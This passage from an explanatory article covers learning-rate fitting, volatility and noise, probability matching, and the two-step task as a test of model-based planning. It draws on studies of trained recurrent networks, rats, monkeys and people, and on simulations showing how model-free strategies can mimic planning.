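3. Turn the values into choice probabilities, P(lever 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂))).
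4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the choices the agent actually made, and keep the α and β that make this product largest.

In the example above, V after two losses is 0.65 for the slow learner and 0.20 for the fast one. If the levers are linked, the other lever's value is 1 − V. With β = 5, the slow learner would then switch with a probability of about 0.19 and the fast learner with a probability of 0.95. A switch at this point is therefore strong evidence for the higher learning rate.

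Wang and colleagues fitted the learning rule to groups of ten episodes that were either all volatile or all calm. A model with a separate learning rate for each group described the network better than one with the rate fixed at 0.5, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The estimated rates were higher in volatile episodes.

Volatile episodes contain more reversals and so more switching, and with a biased method this could look like faster learning. To check for this, the researchers applied the same fit to the choices of the Rescorla-Wagner learner whose true rate was 0.5. Allowing separate rates for the two kinds of episode did not improve the fit, and it recovered the true rate in both. The method therefore did not produce the adjustment found in the network.

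### The 2018 version of the human experiment

In 2018, Wang and colleagues tested eight networks on a task closer to the one Behrens and colleagues had used.

| Element | People in 2007 | Networks in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Blue or green rectangle | Left or right action |
| Size of the prizes | Shown before each choice, adding up to 100 | Shown before each choice, drawn independently |
| Stable block | 120 trials, blue correct on 75% | 100 trials, left pays on 25% or 75% |
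| Volatile block | 170 trials, odds switch every 30 or 40 trials | 100 trials, odds switch every 25 trials |
| Practice | None with this task | 40,000 episodes of 200 trials |

They fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to a sliding window of ten trials, moved forward one trial at a time, to track the learning rate through the episode. As a control, they again fitted a simple learner with a fixed rate and recovered that rate without bias. The networks' fitted rates were higher in volatile blocks than in stable ones, as in people.

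The weights were frozen, so this adjustment happened in the networks' activity. The fitted learning rates were far above the training algorithm's rate of 0.00005, although the two are not strictly comparable, because the training rate scales changes in weights and the fitted rates scale changes in an estimated reward.

Wang and colleagues also found that the activity of 37% of the network's units was related to whether the current block was stable or volatile. Each test episode switched between block types only once, halfway through, so a unit whose activity drifted over time could have appeared to track volatility. They also compared different episodes at the same trial number, which avoids this problem, but the 37% comes from the comparison within episodes.

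### What a fitted learning rate leaves open

A fitted learning rate describes an agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. For example, a player could have no learning rate and track only the probability that lever A is currently the better one. It would know that A gives a reward on either 80% or 20% of pulls, that lever B has the opposite odds, and that these odds have a 4% chance of swapping on each trial.

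Suppose this probability is 0.95, so the player expects an average reward of 0.77 from A. If A then loses three times in a row, the expected reward falls to 0.68, then 0.50, then 0.33. A learner using the Rescorla-Wagner rule would need learning rates of 0.12, 0.26 and 0.33 to match these drops. An experimenter who fitted this rule would conclude that the player learns faster when the odds change, although the player is only switching between two conditions it already knows.

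The 2018 networks could have done something similar. In training, the left lever's odds of giving a reward were always 25% or 75% in stable periods. In volatile periods, the lever gave a reward either every time or never, and these odds had a 20% chance of reversing on each trial. A network could therefore store a handful of conditions in its weights and use the rewards only to identify the current one. The test odds of 20% and 80% were new but close to the training odds.

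The 2016 results also suggest that the network was not simply following the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Wang and colleagues could describe its choices better by adding a lapse rate, a chance of choosing without regard to the values.

Different odds could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose lever A drops from 80% to 50% while lever B stays at 20%. A player that learns a separate value for each lever will mostly stay with A if its learning rate is low. A player that knows only the two old conditions will keep trying B, because it will take a few losses on A as a sign that the odds have swapped.

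Animal experiments face the same problem. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), mice turned a wheel left or right to obtain direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The odds were 70% for one direction and 10% for the other, and they reversed without warning. The researchers fitted several kinds of model to the choices, including some that learn values and some that adjust choice tendencies directly. They say they designed the task to make mice keep adapting, not to tell such models apart.

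### Reversals and inferred value

Some reversal tasks can show whether an animal uses the link between two options. In *A Pallidus-Habenula-Dopamine Pathway Signals Inferred Stimulus Values*, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) trained four monkeys to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. For 24 trials, looking to one side brought apple juice and looking to the other brought nothing. The sides then swapped roles without a signal.

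The second trial after a swap is the important one. Suppose the right side used to bring nothing and has just brought juice. If the right target appears again, the monkey has already experienced its new value. If the left target appears, the monkey can infer that the juice there is gone without having seen that target go unrewarded. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a separate value for each side would still expect juice on the left.

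The researchers measured the monkeys' reaction times and recorded from dopamine neurons and two groups of neurons that influence them. They scored each measure by how far the difference between the targets had moved from its old level (0) to its new one (1). For example, if neurons eventually fire 10 more spikes per second for the rewarded target, the difference starts at −10 after a swap, and a difference of +4 on the second trial scores 0.7.

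All three groups of neurons reflected both inferred and experienced values. In some monkeys, the neurons responded more strongly to experienced values, and these monkeys also learned faster from experience than from inference. The monkeys had practised for about 30,000 trials before the recordings, so they had ample time to learn that the two sides always swapped together. One surprising outcome was then very informative, as it was for Harlow's practised monkeys on their last reversals.

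In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained a network on a simplified version of the task in which the rewarded side could swap every five trials. They calculated its prediction error from its estimate of future reward. After a swap, when only one target had appeared, the prediction error for the other target already reflected its new value the first time it appeared.

The inference could not have earned the network any extra reward, because the network had to respond to whichever target appeared and lost 1 point for a wrong response whatever the target was worth. But training also adjusts the network's estimate of future reward, and that was enough to make it learn the link between the sides.

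The network's activity at the start of a trial fell into two clusters, one for each side that could give the reward, and jumped between them after a surprising outcome. So in this task the network kept track of which of two familiar conditions applied. The dopamine neurons responded more weakly to inferred values than to experienced ones, but the network did not.

### Noise and volatility

A surprising outcome can come from a change in the reward odds or from chance. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) distinguish changes in the true average reward from noise, the chance variation of single outcomes around that average. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but a learner has reason to rely more on the latest outcome when changes are frequent and less when noise is strong.

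For a learner that knows how strong both are, and whose rewards vary along a continuous scale, the best learning rate is

α = (w + v)/(w + v + s),

where w is the learner's uncertainty about the average reward, v is the volatility and s is the noise. If w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the rate is 0.50. Raising v to 3 raises the rate to 0.67, and raising s to 6 instead lowers it to 0.25.

A learner that knows neither the volatility v nor the noise s must estimate both from the pattern of outcomes. When the average reward drifts, consecutive outcomes tend to be similar, whereas noise shifts each outcome independently. Piray and Daw built a model that estimates both quantities. When they removed its ability to estimate noise, it treated noise as volatility and learned faster when the noise increased, although it should have learned more slowly.

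Piray and Daw use the model to explain several animal experiments. Rats learned faster after a few trials on which an expected shock failed to arrive, which fits a rise in estimated volatility. But animals that receive food after a signal only half the time are slower to stop responding when the food stops. A model that tracks only volatility wrongly predicts faster learning here, while the full model attributes the irregular food to noise. Damage to the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, disrupted monkeys more on reversals when rewards were guaranteed than when the odds were 60% and 40%. The model reproduces this if it cannot detect changes in volatility and instead attributes the surprise of a reversal to noise. They acknowledge that their simulations leave out many details of the original experiments and that other explanations may exist.

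Most volatility experiments cannot separate the effects of volatility and noise because each outcome is either a win or a loss. The variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a win, so the odds alone determine the noise. In the training of the 2018 networks, noise also varied with volatility. During volatile periods, each lever either always or never gave a reward, so the outcomes contained no noise, which was a second good reason to learn quickly from them. Wang and colleagues found similar results when they trained networks on odds without this link, so the link does not explain the whole effect.

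Experiments with people have also begun to vary both volatility and noise. Pulcu and Browning (2025) did so in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, measuring choices and pupil size. They point out that there had been less evidence that people respond sensibly to noise than to volatility, and conclude that people respond rationally, given their imprecise estimates of uncertainty. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) notes that researchers also call noise expected uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or stochasticity, which makes the studies harder to compare. Some new work still concentrates on volatility. The model in *Volatility-driven learning in human infants* (2025) predicts the side on which a target will appear, and derives the learning rate from the learner's uncertainty and the volatility.

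Experimenters could apply the same design to artificial agents by giving a network continuous rewards and combining high and low volatility with high and low noise. The fitted learning rate should rise with volatility and fall with noise. A network that had only learned to update faster when outcomes became surprising would raise its rate whether volatility or noise increased.

### Probability matching

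In some tasks, the player's own choices change the odds of reward. Wang and colleagues simulated experiments in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at them. The longer a monkey went without choosing a target, the more likely that target was to give a reward. The chance of reward is 1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1), where p₀ is the target's base chance and n is the number of trials since the monkey last chose it.

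Suppose the base chances are 0.4 and 0.1. A player that always chooses the better target earns 0.40 rewards per trial. A player that chooses the poorer target on every fifth trial, when its chance has risen to 0.41, earns 0.45. This player chooses the better target four times as often as the poorer one and gets about 4.5 times as many rewards from it. Choosing each option roughly in proportion to the rewards it has yielded is called probability matching, and it is close to the best strategy here but a poor one in an ordinary bandit. With fixed odds of 70% and 30%, a player that chooses the better lever 70% of the time earns 0.58 per trial, compared with 0.70 for always choosing it.

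The monkeys matched their choices to the rewards they received, and so did the network with its weights frozen. The network also did this when the base chances of reward were between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.3 and 0.4, ranges that Wang and colleagues had left out of training. Recent rewards influenced its choices more than older ones, in a pattern like the monkeys'. Some of its units reflected the last choice, the last reward and the current value of a choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.

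Since the task rewards matching, the result shows that training can find a strategy suited to the task. It is weaker evidence that networks and monkeys arrive at that strategy by the same process. Training on ordinary bandits would give networks no incentive to match.

### Mice that improve at changing bandits

Hattori and colleagues trained mice to lick one of two spouts under a similar rule. On each trial, one spout had a 60% chance of receiving a drop of water and the other had a 10% chance. In other periods, the chances were 52.5% and 17.5%. A drop stayed until the mouse licked that spout.

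Over the training sessions, the mice based their choices more and more on the rewards of the last few trials, and the way they weighted those rewards became more stable. The networks that Hattori and colleagues trained on the task changed in the same two ways. Unlike the mice, the networks also learned to alternate between the spouts regardless of reward, which helps because a spout that has not been chosen recently probably holds water. Both learned to follow the changing odds, so an experimenter who looked only at the rise in scores would have missed this difference in strategy.

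Expert mice did not need to strengthen connections in the orbitofrontal cortex further, but they still needed the region's activity. In another experiment, Hattori and colleagues used light to silence it on about 13% of trials. On those trials, the mice's choices hardly depended on past rewards and instead followed each mouse's existing preference for one side. The influence of past rewards largely returned on the following trials. Silencing 30% of the units in the trained networks also weakened the influence of past rewards.

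Older work on monkeys also points to the orbitofrontal cortex. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes macaques that got faster at adjusting to reversals with practice. Macaques without an orbitofrontal cortex took much longer to adjust and hardly improved.

In Hattori's experiment, the mice chose between the same two spouts, with the same few pairs of reward odds, in every session. The results show that they got better at following changes of a familiar kind. To find out whether the skill is more general, researchers would have to test whether expert mice initially do better than untrained mice when given new odds or a new pair of actions.

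## The two-step task as a test of planning

In a bandit task, each choice leads directly to its outcome, so a player who simply repeats rewarded choices behaves much like one who predicts the outcome of each option and picks the better one. To tell these players apart, experimenters need a task in which a choice leads first to a new situation and only then to a reward. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task for this purpose in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

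### Repeating what paid or looking ahead

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought learning happened when rewards strengthened the actions that led to them. Edward Tolman argued that rats also learn a map of a maze and use it to choose a route. In the classic experiments, rats first explored a maze without food. When food appeared later, they learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze, although no reward had strengthened any of their earlier turns. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, note that maze experiments are hard to control, and that animals may have special mechanisms for finding their way.

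In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) used a devaluation test. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats dislike the pellets by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the final test, the lever no longer delivered anything, and the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less than the others.

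The test has to take place without pellets, because otherwise a rat could learn from the taste that pressing no longer brings food it likes. A rat that only repeats rewarded actions has no reason to press less, since its earlier presses brought food it liked. A rat that does press less must be using what it knows about the food the lever delivers and how much it now wants that food. Psychologists call this behaviour goal-directed. After extended training under some reward schedules, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, which is called a habit. Dolan and Dayan describe the same change in people after long practice.

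Devaluing a reward can affect the actions that lead to it differently. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions for a sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single pairing of the sugar with illness, the rats performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. They performed the first action less often only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. An animal may thus adjust the action next to the reward without adjusting the earlier one, which is the kind of choice the two-step task measures.

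### Model-free and model-based control

In reinforcement learning, model-free control stores a value for each action and corrects it after each outcome, much as the Rescorla-Wagner rule does. It takes little computation, but the stored value changes only when the learner has new experience.

Model-based control uses a model of the task, made up of the probability that each action leads to each state and the current worth of those states. The learner calculates the value of each action from the model when it has to choose, so its choices can change as soon as the worth of a state changes. The disadvantage is that the amount of calculation grows quickly as the learner looks further ahead. With two actions and two possible next states for each action, looking one step ahead involves four branches, and looking five steps ahead involves 1,024.

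Dolan and Dayan associate habits with model-free control and goal-directed behaviour with model-based control. A standard devaluation test changes a reward's value once, but Daw and colleagues wanted the value to keep changing so they could observe the same person's response on hundreds of trials.

### The original task

Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. In the first stage of each trial, they chose between two options marked with arbitrary Tibetan characters. The choice led to one of two second-stage states with different colours, say pink and blue. Option A led to the pink state 70% of the time and the blue state 30% of the time, and option B had the opposite odds. A transition is common if it leads to the state that the chosen option usually reaches, and rare otherwise.

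In the second stage, the person chose between two further options and received either money or nothing. Each of the four second-stage options, two in each state, had its own chance of paying. These chances drifted independently between 25% and 75%, typically by a percentage point or two per trial, so participants had to keep learning. The transition odds stayed the same throughout. The researchers told participants this in advance, and also that each first-stage option mostly led to one of the states, but not which one. Participants practised for 50 trials with different pictures.

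Trials with a rare transition best distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a person chooses A, lands in the blue state and wins. A model-free learner credits the win to A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the winning option in the blue state, which raises the value of B more than that of A because B leads to the blue state more often.

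For example, suppose the best pink option seems to win 70% of the time and the best blue option 40%. The model-based value of A is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.61, and B's is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.49. If the win raises the estimate for the blue option to 55%, A rises to 0.655 and B to 0.595, so A's lead shrinks from 0.12 to 0.06. A person whose choices are somewhat variable will therefore choose B more often than before, even though A has just led to a win.

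### The stay probability

To find such patterns, Daw and colleagues sorted the trials into four groups by whether the transition was common or rare and whether the person won. For each group, they calculated the stay probability, the share of trials after which the person made the same first choice again. The table shows what each kind of learner tends to do.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
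|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Stays | Stays |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Stays | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Stays |

The two learners differ only in the last two rows. For a model-free learner, a reward raises the stay probability by the same amount after either kind of transition. For a model-based learner, a reward raises it after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one, a statistical interaction between reward and transition.

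Suppose a person stays on 80% of trials after a common transition with a reward and 60% after a common transition without one. After rare transitions, the person stays 70% of the time with a reward and 65% without one. A reward then raises the stay probability by 20 points after common transitions and 5 points after rare ones. The average of these, 12.5 points, is the effect of reward, and the difference, 15 points, is the interaction. A purely model-free learner would have an interaction of 0, and a purely model-based learner would have no average effect of reward, so this person shows signs of both kinds of control.

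### A mixed pattern in people

As a group, the participants showed both a reward effect and an interaction, and neither was likely to be due to chance. Of the 17 participants, 14 had a positive reward effect, 10 had a positive interaction, and 7 had both. Participants also tended to repeat their first-stage choice from the previous trial, regardless of what had happened on that trial.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person calculates both model-free and model-based values and chooses by a weighted average of them. The median weight on model-based values was 39%, and the middle half of participants fell between 29% and 59%. The combined model fitted the group's choices better than a model of either kind of learning alone, so people probably used both, but to differing degrees.

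Brain scans during the task showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from dopamine neurons, reflected model-based predictions as well as model-free ones. Activity there usually follows reward prediction errors, which most researchers had thought were model-free. People whose choices were more model-based also tended to have more model-based activity, although this relationship is based on only 17 people.

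Later experiments suggest that the model-based share depends on mental resources. According to Dolan and Dayan, people became largely model-free while doing a demanding second task, and more model-based after taking L-DOPA, a drug that increases dopamine. The mixed pattern does not appear in every group. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither the brain-injured patients nor the healthy volunteers showed evidence of model-based planning on the task. All the groups still chose the better first option more often than chance, so scoring above chance on this task does not show that someone is planning.

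### A version for a network

A network trained by reward will learn to look ahead only if doing so earns it more reward. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated the original task and found that planning did not improve performance. In 2016, Wang and colleagues therefore used a modified version that favours model-based control more strongly and has no choice in the second stage. Each second-stage state has a single probability of reward, 90% for one state and 10% for the other. The table shows this version in the format that Miconi proposed.

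| Element | Two-step task of 2016 |
|---|---|
| States | State 0 for the first choice, states 1 and 2 for the second stage |
| Stimulus | A different one for each state, the same in every problem |
| Actions | 0 and 1 |
| Transitions from state 0 | Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 and to state 2 with probability 0.25, and action 1 does the opposite |
| Transitions from states 1 and 2 | Back to state 0, whatever the action |
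| Reward rule 1 | From state 1 or 2, any action: reward 1 with probability 0.1 |
| Reward rule 2 | From the special state, any action: reward 1 with probability 0.9 |
| Special state | State 1 or state 2, drawn at random for every new problem |
| End of the episode | After 10 trials, or 20 steps |

Problems differ only in which state is the special, richer one, so the network can store the transition probabilities in its weights, whereas the people in the original experiment had to discover which option led where. Even if the network behaves like a model-based learner, during the episode it learns only which state is richer and combines this with the stored transition probabilities.

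Choosing the action that usually leads to the richer state earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 rewards per trial on average, and choosing the other action earns 0.30. (Wang and colleagues give 0.9 and 0.1 as the values of the two first actions, but those are the values of the second-stage states.)

### One trial worked through

At the start of an episode, each second-stage state is equally likely to be the richer one. Suppose the agent chooses action 0, which usually leads to state 1, but a rare transition takes it to state 2, where it gets a reward.

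1. The reward would have had a 90% chance if state 2 were the richer state and a 10% chance if it were the poorer one. Since both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that state 2 is the richer one is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9.
2. The expected reward in state 2 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In state 1 it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
3. Staying with action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 and to state 2 with probability 0.25, so it is worth 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.34.
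4. Switching to action 1 reverses these probabilities and is worth 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.66.

After a rare transition with a reward, the agent should switch, because staying is worth 0.34 and switching is worth 0.66. After a rare transition without a reward, these values are reversed. After a common transition, staying is worth 0.66 if the agent got a reward and 0.34 if it did not.

A player who always makes the better choice on trial 2 thus earns an average of 0.66 on that trial. A player who stays after any reward and switches after any failure earns 0.58, because this rule leads to the wrong choice after every rare transition. A player who guesses earns 0.50. In this version, a network that takes the transition into account therefore gets more reward than one that ignores it, so training can favour networks that do so.

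The evidence also adds up over the episode. Each outcome raises ninefold the odds that one of the two states is the richer one. After three outcomes that all point to state 1, the probability that it is the richer one is 0.999, and a fourth outcome that points to state 2 only lowers it to 0.988. An ideal player would then repeat its choice after a single failure. The four stay probabilities therefore depend on how far into the episode the trials are. Averaged over ten trials, they differ less than the values on trial 2 suggest, so scoring that trial separately would be a clearer test.

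### What the network did in 2016

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of network and training algorithm as in their bandit experiments, and also gave the network the current state as an input. They tested it with frozen weights and calculated its stay probabilities as Daw and colleagues had done.

The network showed the model-based pattern, with no sign of a model-free component. It tended to stay after a reward that followed a common transition or a failure that followed a rare one, and to switch otherwise. As in the bandit tasks, its performance fell to chance without the reward input.

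This was striking because the training algorithm, advantage actor-critic, is model-free. It makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed them, without building a model of the transitions or searching through one. If a first choice led to a reward through a rare transition, the algorithm would strengthen the tendency to make that choice. But the network's choices depend on the history of the episode, and over thousands of episodes the algorithm also strengthened the tendency to switch after a rewarded rare transition, because switching usually earned more reward. Slow learning that only reinforces rewarded actions can therefore produce a network that learns quickly within an episode and does not simply repeat rewarded choices.

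### Networks and rats

In 2018, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version based on one that Miller and colleagues had used with rats. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes the rat version in detail. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice port makes a particular outcome port available 80% of the time and the other outcome port 20% of the time. A sound and a light show the rat which outcome port it can enter, so it has no second choice to make. One outcome port gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap at unpredictable intervals.

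The networks' version also had common transitions of 80%, but one second-stage state gave rewards 90% of the time and the other 10%. These odds had a 2.5% chance of switching on each trial. Each episode lasted 100 trials, so the richer state could change two or three times before the network's memory was reset. A network could no longer identify the richer state once and then stop learning. Wang and colleagues trained eight networks for 10,000 episodes each, froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 more episodes.

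All eight networks showed the model-based pattern in their stay probabilities, as did six rats from Miller's experiment. The stay probability reflects only the last trial, so Wang and colleagues also examined how each of the four kinds of trial influenced choices up to five trials later. The networks again resembled the rats, this time a group of 21. According to Wang and colleagues, the pattern over several trials rules out one model-free explanation of the rats' choices.

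Rats match the networks more closely than people do, because people's choices reflected a mix of planning and model-free learning. In the 2022 study, Miller and colleagues fitted a model to the choices of 19 rats that combined planning with a tendency to repeat choices, a preference for or against choices that had led to rare transitions, and a bias towards one side. Removing any of these four components made the fit much worse, and adding model-free learning did not make it substantially better. Rats and networks could still differ in ways that the model-based pattern alone does not reveal, such as how strongly they repeat choices regardless of the outcome.

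### The network's prediction errors

Daw and colleagues had found a mixture of model-free and model-based signals in the human striatum, so Wang and colleagues looked for the same mixture in a network. They calculated its reward prediction errors as they had in their reversal task. For comparison, they ran a model-based and a model-free learner through the same trials and recorded each learner's prediction errors.

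The two reference learners can expect different rewards in a state they have not just visited, as with the inferred values in the monkeys' reversal task. After the trial worked through above, the model-based learner expects a reward of only about 0.2 in state 1, while the model-free learner's expectation is unchanged. If both next land in state 1 and get a reward, the model-based learner has the larger reward prediction error.

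On most trials, however, the two sets of prediction errors are fairly similar, so a network that matched one would also partly match the other. Wang and colleagues therefore removed from the model-free errors everything the model-based errors could predict, and compared the network only with what was left.

The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors (r² = 0.89). The remaining part of the model-free errors accounted for almost none of it (r² = 0.00000058). The network's prediction errors were almost purely model-based, like its choices. In people, the brain signal also matched the choices, but both were a mix of model-based and model-free.

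The figures come from 30 episodes of one of the eight networks, although Wang and colleagues say that other runs gave very similar patterns. They show that the network's expectations followed the evidence about which state was richer, but not that the network calculated those expectations by looking ahead. The model-based reference learner tracked the probability that a given state was the richer one, and a network that had stored an expected reward for each value of that probability would produce the same prediction errors.

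### An account of the brain, and a caveat

Wang and colleagues proposed that something similar happens in the brain. Dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex by model-free learning, and the trained cortex's activity then produces model-based behavior. In the usual account, dopamine drives model-free learning while the prefrontal cortex carries out model-based control. Their proposal would explain why dopamine signals reflect a task's structure, since the predictions those signals depend on would come from the trained cortex.

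The simulations show that such a mechanism is possible, but not that the brain uses it. Animal experiments can test the proposal. If it is right, disrupting brief dopamine signals during an animal's initial training should hinder the development of model-based choices, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex or the parts of the striatum connected to it should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals.

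In the 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues cautioned against taking the stay probabilities as proof of planning. They cited *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. A model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern if its description of the current situation includes the right information, and Wang and colleagues wrote, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates".

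Wang and colleagues did not expect this of every network trained in the same way. They pointed to work from 2007 by Roman Ilin and colleagues, in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a method that finds the best route by calculating the value of every position. The layout of those mazes changed from problem to problem, whereas the transitions in the two-step task never changed. Wang and colleagues expected that training on problems that vary widely but share some structure would produce learning procedures somewhere between model-free and model-based control.

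## How an agent can pass the two-step task without planning

Wang and colleagues based their caution about the stay probabilities on simulations by Akam and colleagues in which several artificial learners played the two-step task. The simulations show how an agent can produce the planning pattern without looking ahead, and which analyses would reveal that it isn't planning.

### Does planning pay?

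Akam and colleagues first compared a planner that knew the transition odds with a model-free learner on the original task, in which option A usually leads to the pink state and option B to the blue one. With the best settings for each, the planner got a reward on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. An agent that chose at random in the first stage and learned only which second-stage options were good did about as well.

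Planning gains so little because the first choice has little effect on the chance of reward. The values of A and B differ by only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the difference in value between the two states. If the best pink option gives a reward 60% of the time and the best blue one 50%, choosing A instead of B raises the chance of reward by 4 percentage points.

The researchers then simplified the task. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and the second stage offered no choice. One second-stage state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Always choosing the better option would earn an average of 0.68 rewards per trial, and guessing would earn 0.50. The planner earned 0.649 and the model-free learner 0.594, so planning now gave an advantage. Miller's rats and the 2018 networks were tested on very similar versions.

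### How a model-free learner comes to look like a planner

On the simplified task, the model-free learner's stay probabilities showed an interaction between reward and transition, which is usually a sign of planning. Although the learner ignores transitions, the interaction arose because of what it already knew before the trial began.

The learner usually chooses correctly when it has a clear preference and makes most of its mistakes when the two options seem about equally good. The chance of either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80 after a correct choice, but only 0.20 after a wrong one. Sorting trials by transition and reward therefore also sorts them by how strongly the learner preferred its choice beforehand.

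Suppose the learner chooses correctly on 75% of trials, which is about what a score of 0.594 implies. Suppose also that the chosen option's value exceeds the other's by 0.4 before a correct choice and by 0.1 before a wrong one, and that a reward raises this lead by 0.2 and a failure lowers it by 0.2. The last column applies the earlier formula for choice probabilities to the average lead, with β = 3.

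| Last trial | Correct choices | Average lead before | Average lead after | Stay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 92% | 0.38 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Common transition, no reward | 43% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 52% |
| Rare transition, reward | 43% | 0.23 | 0.43 | 78% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 92% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 63% |

A reward raises the stay probability by 33 percentage points after a common transition and by 15 after a rare one, although it changes the lead by the same amount in both cases. If each outcome moved the lead by only 0.05 and the starting leads were the same, a reward after a rare transition would lower the stay probability, so a slow model-free learner could show the full planning pattern.

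In the simulations, the false interaction appeared over a wide range of settings, both when the reward probabilities drifted and when they stayed fixed at 80% and 20%. It disappeared when both states gave rewards 50% of the time, since no choice was then correct. The effect was tiny in the original task, and Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines earlier findings on people. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also warns that small changes to the task can make purely model-free agents show the interaction.

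### Correcting the analysis

An earlier study had proposed a correction, and the simulations confirmed that it works. The usual analysis is a logistic regression that estimates how much the last trial's reward, its transition and their interaction each raise or lower the probability of staying. The correction adds a fourth feature, whether the choice was correct, meaning that it usually leads to the richer state.

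The example above shows why this helps. For correct choices, the lead is 0.4 before every trial. A reward raises it to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.2, whatever the transition. Once the regression takes correctness into account, the transition explains no additional variation.

With the added predictor, the interaction vanished for the model-free learner. For the planner it shrank by about a third but remained clear, so even a real planner's interaction partly reflects what it knew before the trial. When the reward odds drifted, the researchers had to replace the yes-or-no predictor with the size of the difference between the two states' odds. Adding the predictor also means the regression needs more data, because correct choices and the interaction tend to occur together and their effects are harder to separate. This is a minor problem for artificial agents, because a program can generate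 as many trials as necessary.

### A fixed rule based on the last reward

The correction does not help against a learner that uses the transitions without looking ahead. Akam and colleagues called one such strategy "reward-as-cue". The learner treats the place where it last received a reward as a signal, much as an animal might learn to press a lever when a light comes on.

1. At the end of each trial, the agent notes the second-stage state it reached and whether it got a reward. This gives four possible situations.
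2. The agent keeps separate values for A and B in each situation, and updates them by ordinary model-free learning.
3. Over many swaps of the richer state, the values settle into a fixed rule. After a reward in pink or a failure in blue, the agent chooses A. After a reward in blue or a failure in pink, it chooses B.

The values settle because the best choice in each situation does not depend on the current block. If the agent begins by choosing at random, then after a reward in pink there is an 80% chance that pink is the richer state. Choosing A next earns 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61 on average, and choosing B earns 0.39. The better and worse choices earn these same averages in the other three situations.

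The rule produces exactly the pattern of choices that planning would. If the agent chooses A, lands in blue through a rare transition and gets a reward, it chooses B next, but without predicting where B will lead. It could follow the rule without knowing that choosing A or B affects whether it lands in pink or blue.

The rule also scores fairly well. It is right 80% of the time within a block, which gives about 0.60 rewards per trial in the simplified task, slightly more than the ordinary model-free learner gets. In the 2018 version of the task used with the networks, where the reward probabilities are 90% and 10%, the rule would choose correctly on 88% of trials and earn about 0.68 rewards per trial, when the highest possible average is 0.74. A good score is therefore not enough to tell whether an agent is using this rule.

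The second trial of an episode can't distinguish the fixed rule from the best possible strategy either, because the agent has seen only one outcome and the two are the same. Scoring that trial separately shows whether a network takes the transition into account, but only later trials can show whether it remembers anything older than the last outcome.

### Inferring which state is richer

In the other strategy, which Akam and colleagues called "latent-state", the agent remembers much more. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions. Either pink gives rewards 80% of the time and blue 20%, or the reverse. The agent keeps a probability for each condition and updates both after every trial.

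1. The agent multiplies the odds that pink is the richer state by 4 after a reward in pink or a failure in blue, and divides them by 4 after a reward in blue or a failure in pink. The factor is 0.8/0.2.
2. It allows for a swap since the last trial. With blocks of 50 trials, the chance is about 2%, which pulls the probability slightly towards 0.5.
3. It usually chooses A if pink is more likely to be the richer state and B if blue is. This last step is a fixed rule, and the agent does not calculate the value of either option.

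The table shows this learner, the reward-as-cue rule and a planner on the same four trials, with A chosen every time. The planner's estimate for each state starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to each new outcome, as in the simulations.

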